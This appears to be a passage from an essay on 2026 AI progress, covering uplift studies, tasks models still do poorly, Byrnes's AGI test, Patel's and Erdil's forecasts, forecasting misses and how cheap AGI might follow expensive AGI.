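METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much that assistance has improved. In a small pilot, people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight.

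### What the systems still do badly

Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

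Even within AI research, AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Most of these weaknesses are in work that can't be graded automatically. Companies improve their models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

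Byrnes's test for AGI, growing a new company to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, depends heavily on judgement of this kind. He predicted that language models would never pass it, and none has so far. Paktechstan, the news site that published Faisal's article, also reported in a headline that AI agents ran 15 real businesses for 77 hours and every one lost money. That is too short a time to judge a business, but no current system shows any sign of being close to passing Byrnes's test.

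The test is also so hard that almost nobody could pass it, and people who can't still have general intelligence. A system might fail because banks wouldn't give it an account, and even a system that could pass would probably take years to do so, too late for the result to be useful as a warning.

The ARC-AGI-3 results fit less well with Byrnes's view that language models mostly imitate and are poor at working things out. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games that weren't public, and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Byrnes could reply that running a company takes years of learning, whereas a game is over quickly and its rules never change. That distinction is fair, but it is a narrower claim than saying these models can't figure things out.

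### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November. In his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*).

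A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where models went from school competitions to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *Grant Sanderson*, a July interview, Patel had already described mathematics as a preview of what would happen in other fields. The interview also gives a reason for caution. Three years earlier, Patel had asked Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson thought it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now says Sanderson was right. Progress may also be slower in other fields because most of them lack proofs that a computer can check.

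Ege Erdil, one of the winners of the prize for criticising Cannell, expects this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Automating everything is probably harder than matching experts, so he and Patel may disagree by less than ten years. Evidence from real workplaces fits Erdil's forecast better, while the acceleration at Anthropic fits Patel's.

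### What the companies planned and what surprised people

Companies deliberately spent enormous sums to make this progress, so it was not an accident in the ordinary sense. But people who follow AI closely have repeatedly failed to predict what the spending would produce, or when.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she thought her guess was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

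Even developers don't always know what their own systems can do. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when OpenAI showed that two settings could raise its ARC-AGI-3 score fivefold. The model already had this ability when it was officially tested, but its score didn't reflect it.

A more genuine accident happened at Cognizant, a technology company. Its researchers wanted to train a program to judge possible answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but it didn't work as well as they had hoped. To test it, they had built a small model that proposed answers, and this model turned out to be the better discovery. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles in a little over four hours on one H100 GPU, including training (Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026)). So people can stumble on a method that needs surprisingly little computing while looking for something else. But this model was a puzzle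 solver, and they had designed it around the layout of the puzzles.

### From expensive AGI to cheap AGI

If a company builds AGI at enormous cost, that will not rule out much cheaper designs, and the cost would probably then fall. Suppose the first AGI takes 10^27 FLOP to train, the figure used earlier to illustrate Greenblatt's view. That is roughly 80,000 times what Byrnes's ten H100s could do in two weeks. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, closing that gap would take about ten years. If it fell tenfold each year, it would take about five. The expensive AGI could shorten this by doing the research itself, but it could also make little difference if the remaining gains work only on large computers.

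Cheap successes on a single test are weak evidence that a cheap AGI is near. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. In the 2026 ARC Prize contest, an open-source system that runs offline scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Both results are impressive, but designers can put a lot of their own understanding of a test into the program. In March, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with software that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same software.

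Better evidence would be a small model that did well on many unrelated tasks its designers hadn't prepared for, without having learned from a larger model. Another sign would be a model that learned law or chemistry from roughly as much reading as a student does. A new method that had a large advantage over transformers on a single gaming card would also be significant, because most of the past decade's gains appeared only in large training runs. So would a small system that kept getting better at an ordinary job for months, as a new employee does, because a puzzle solver can't do that.

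If companies built an expensive AGI, set thousands of copies to work on making it cheaper, and after several years had cut the cost only tenfold, it would be much harder to believe that a far simpler design existed and could be found.
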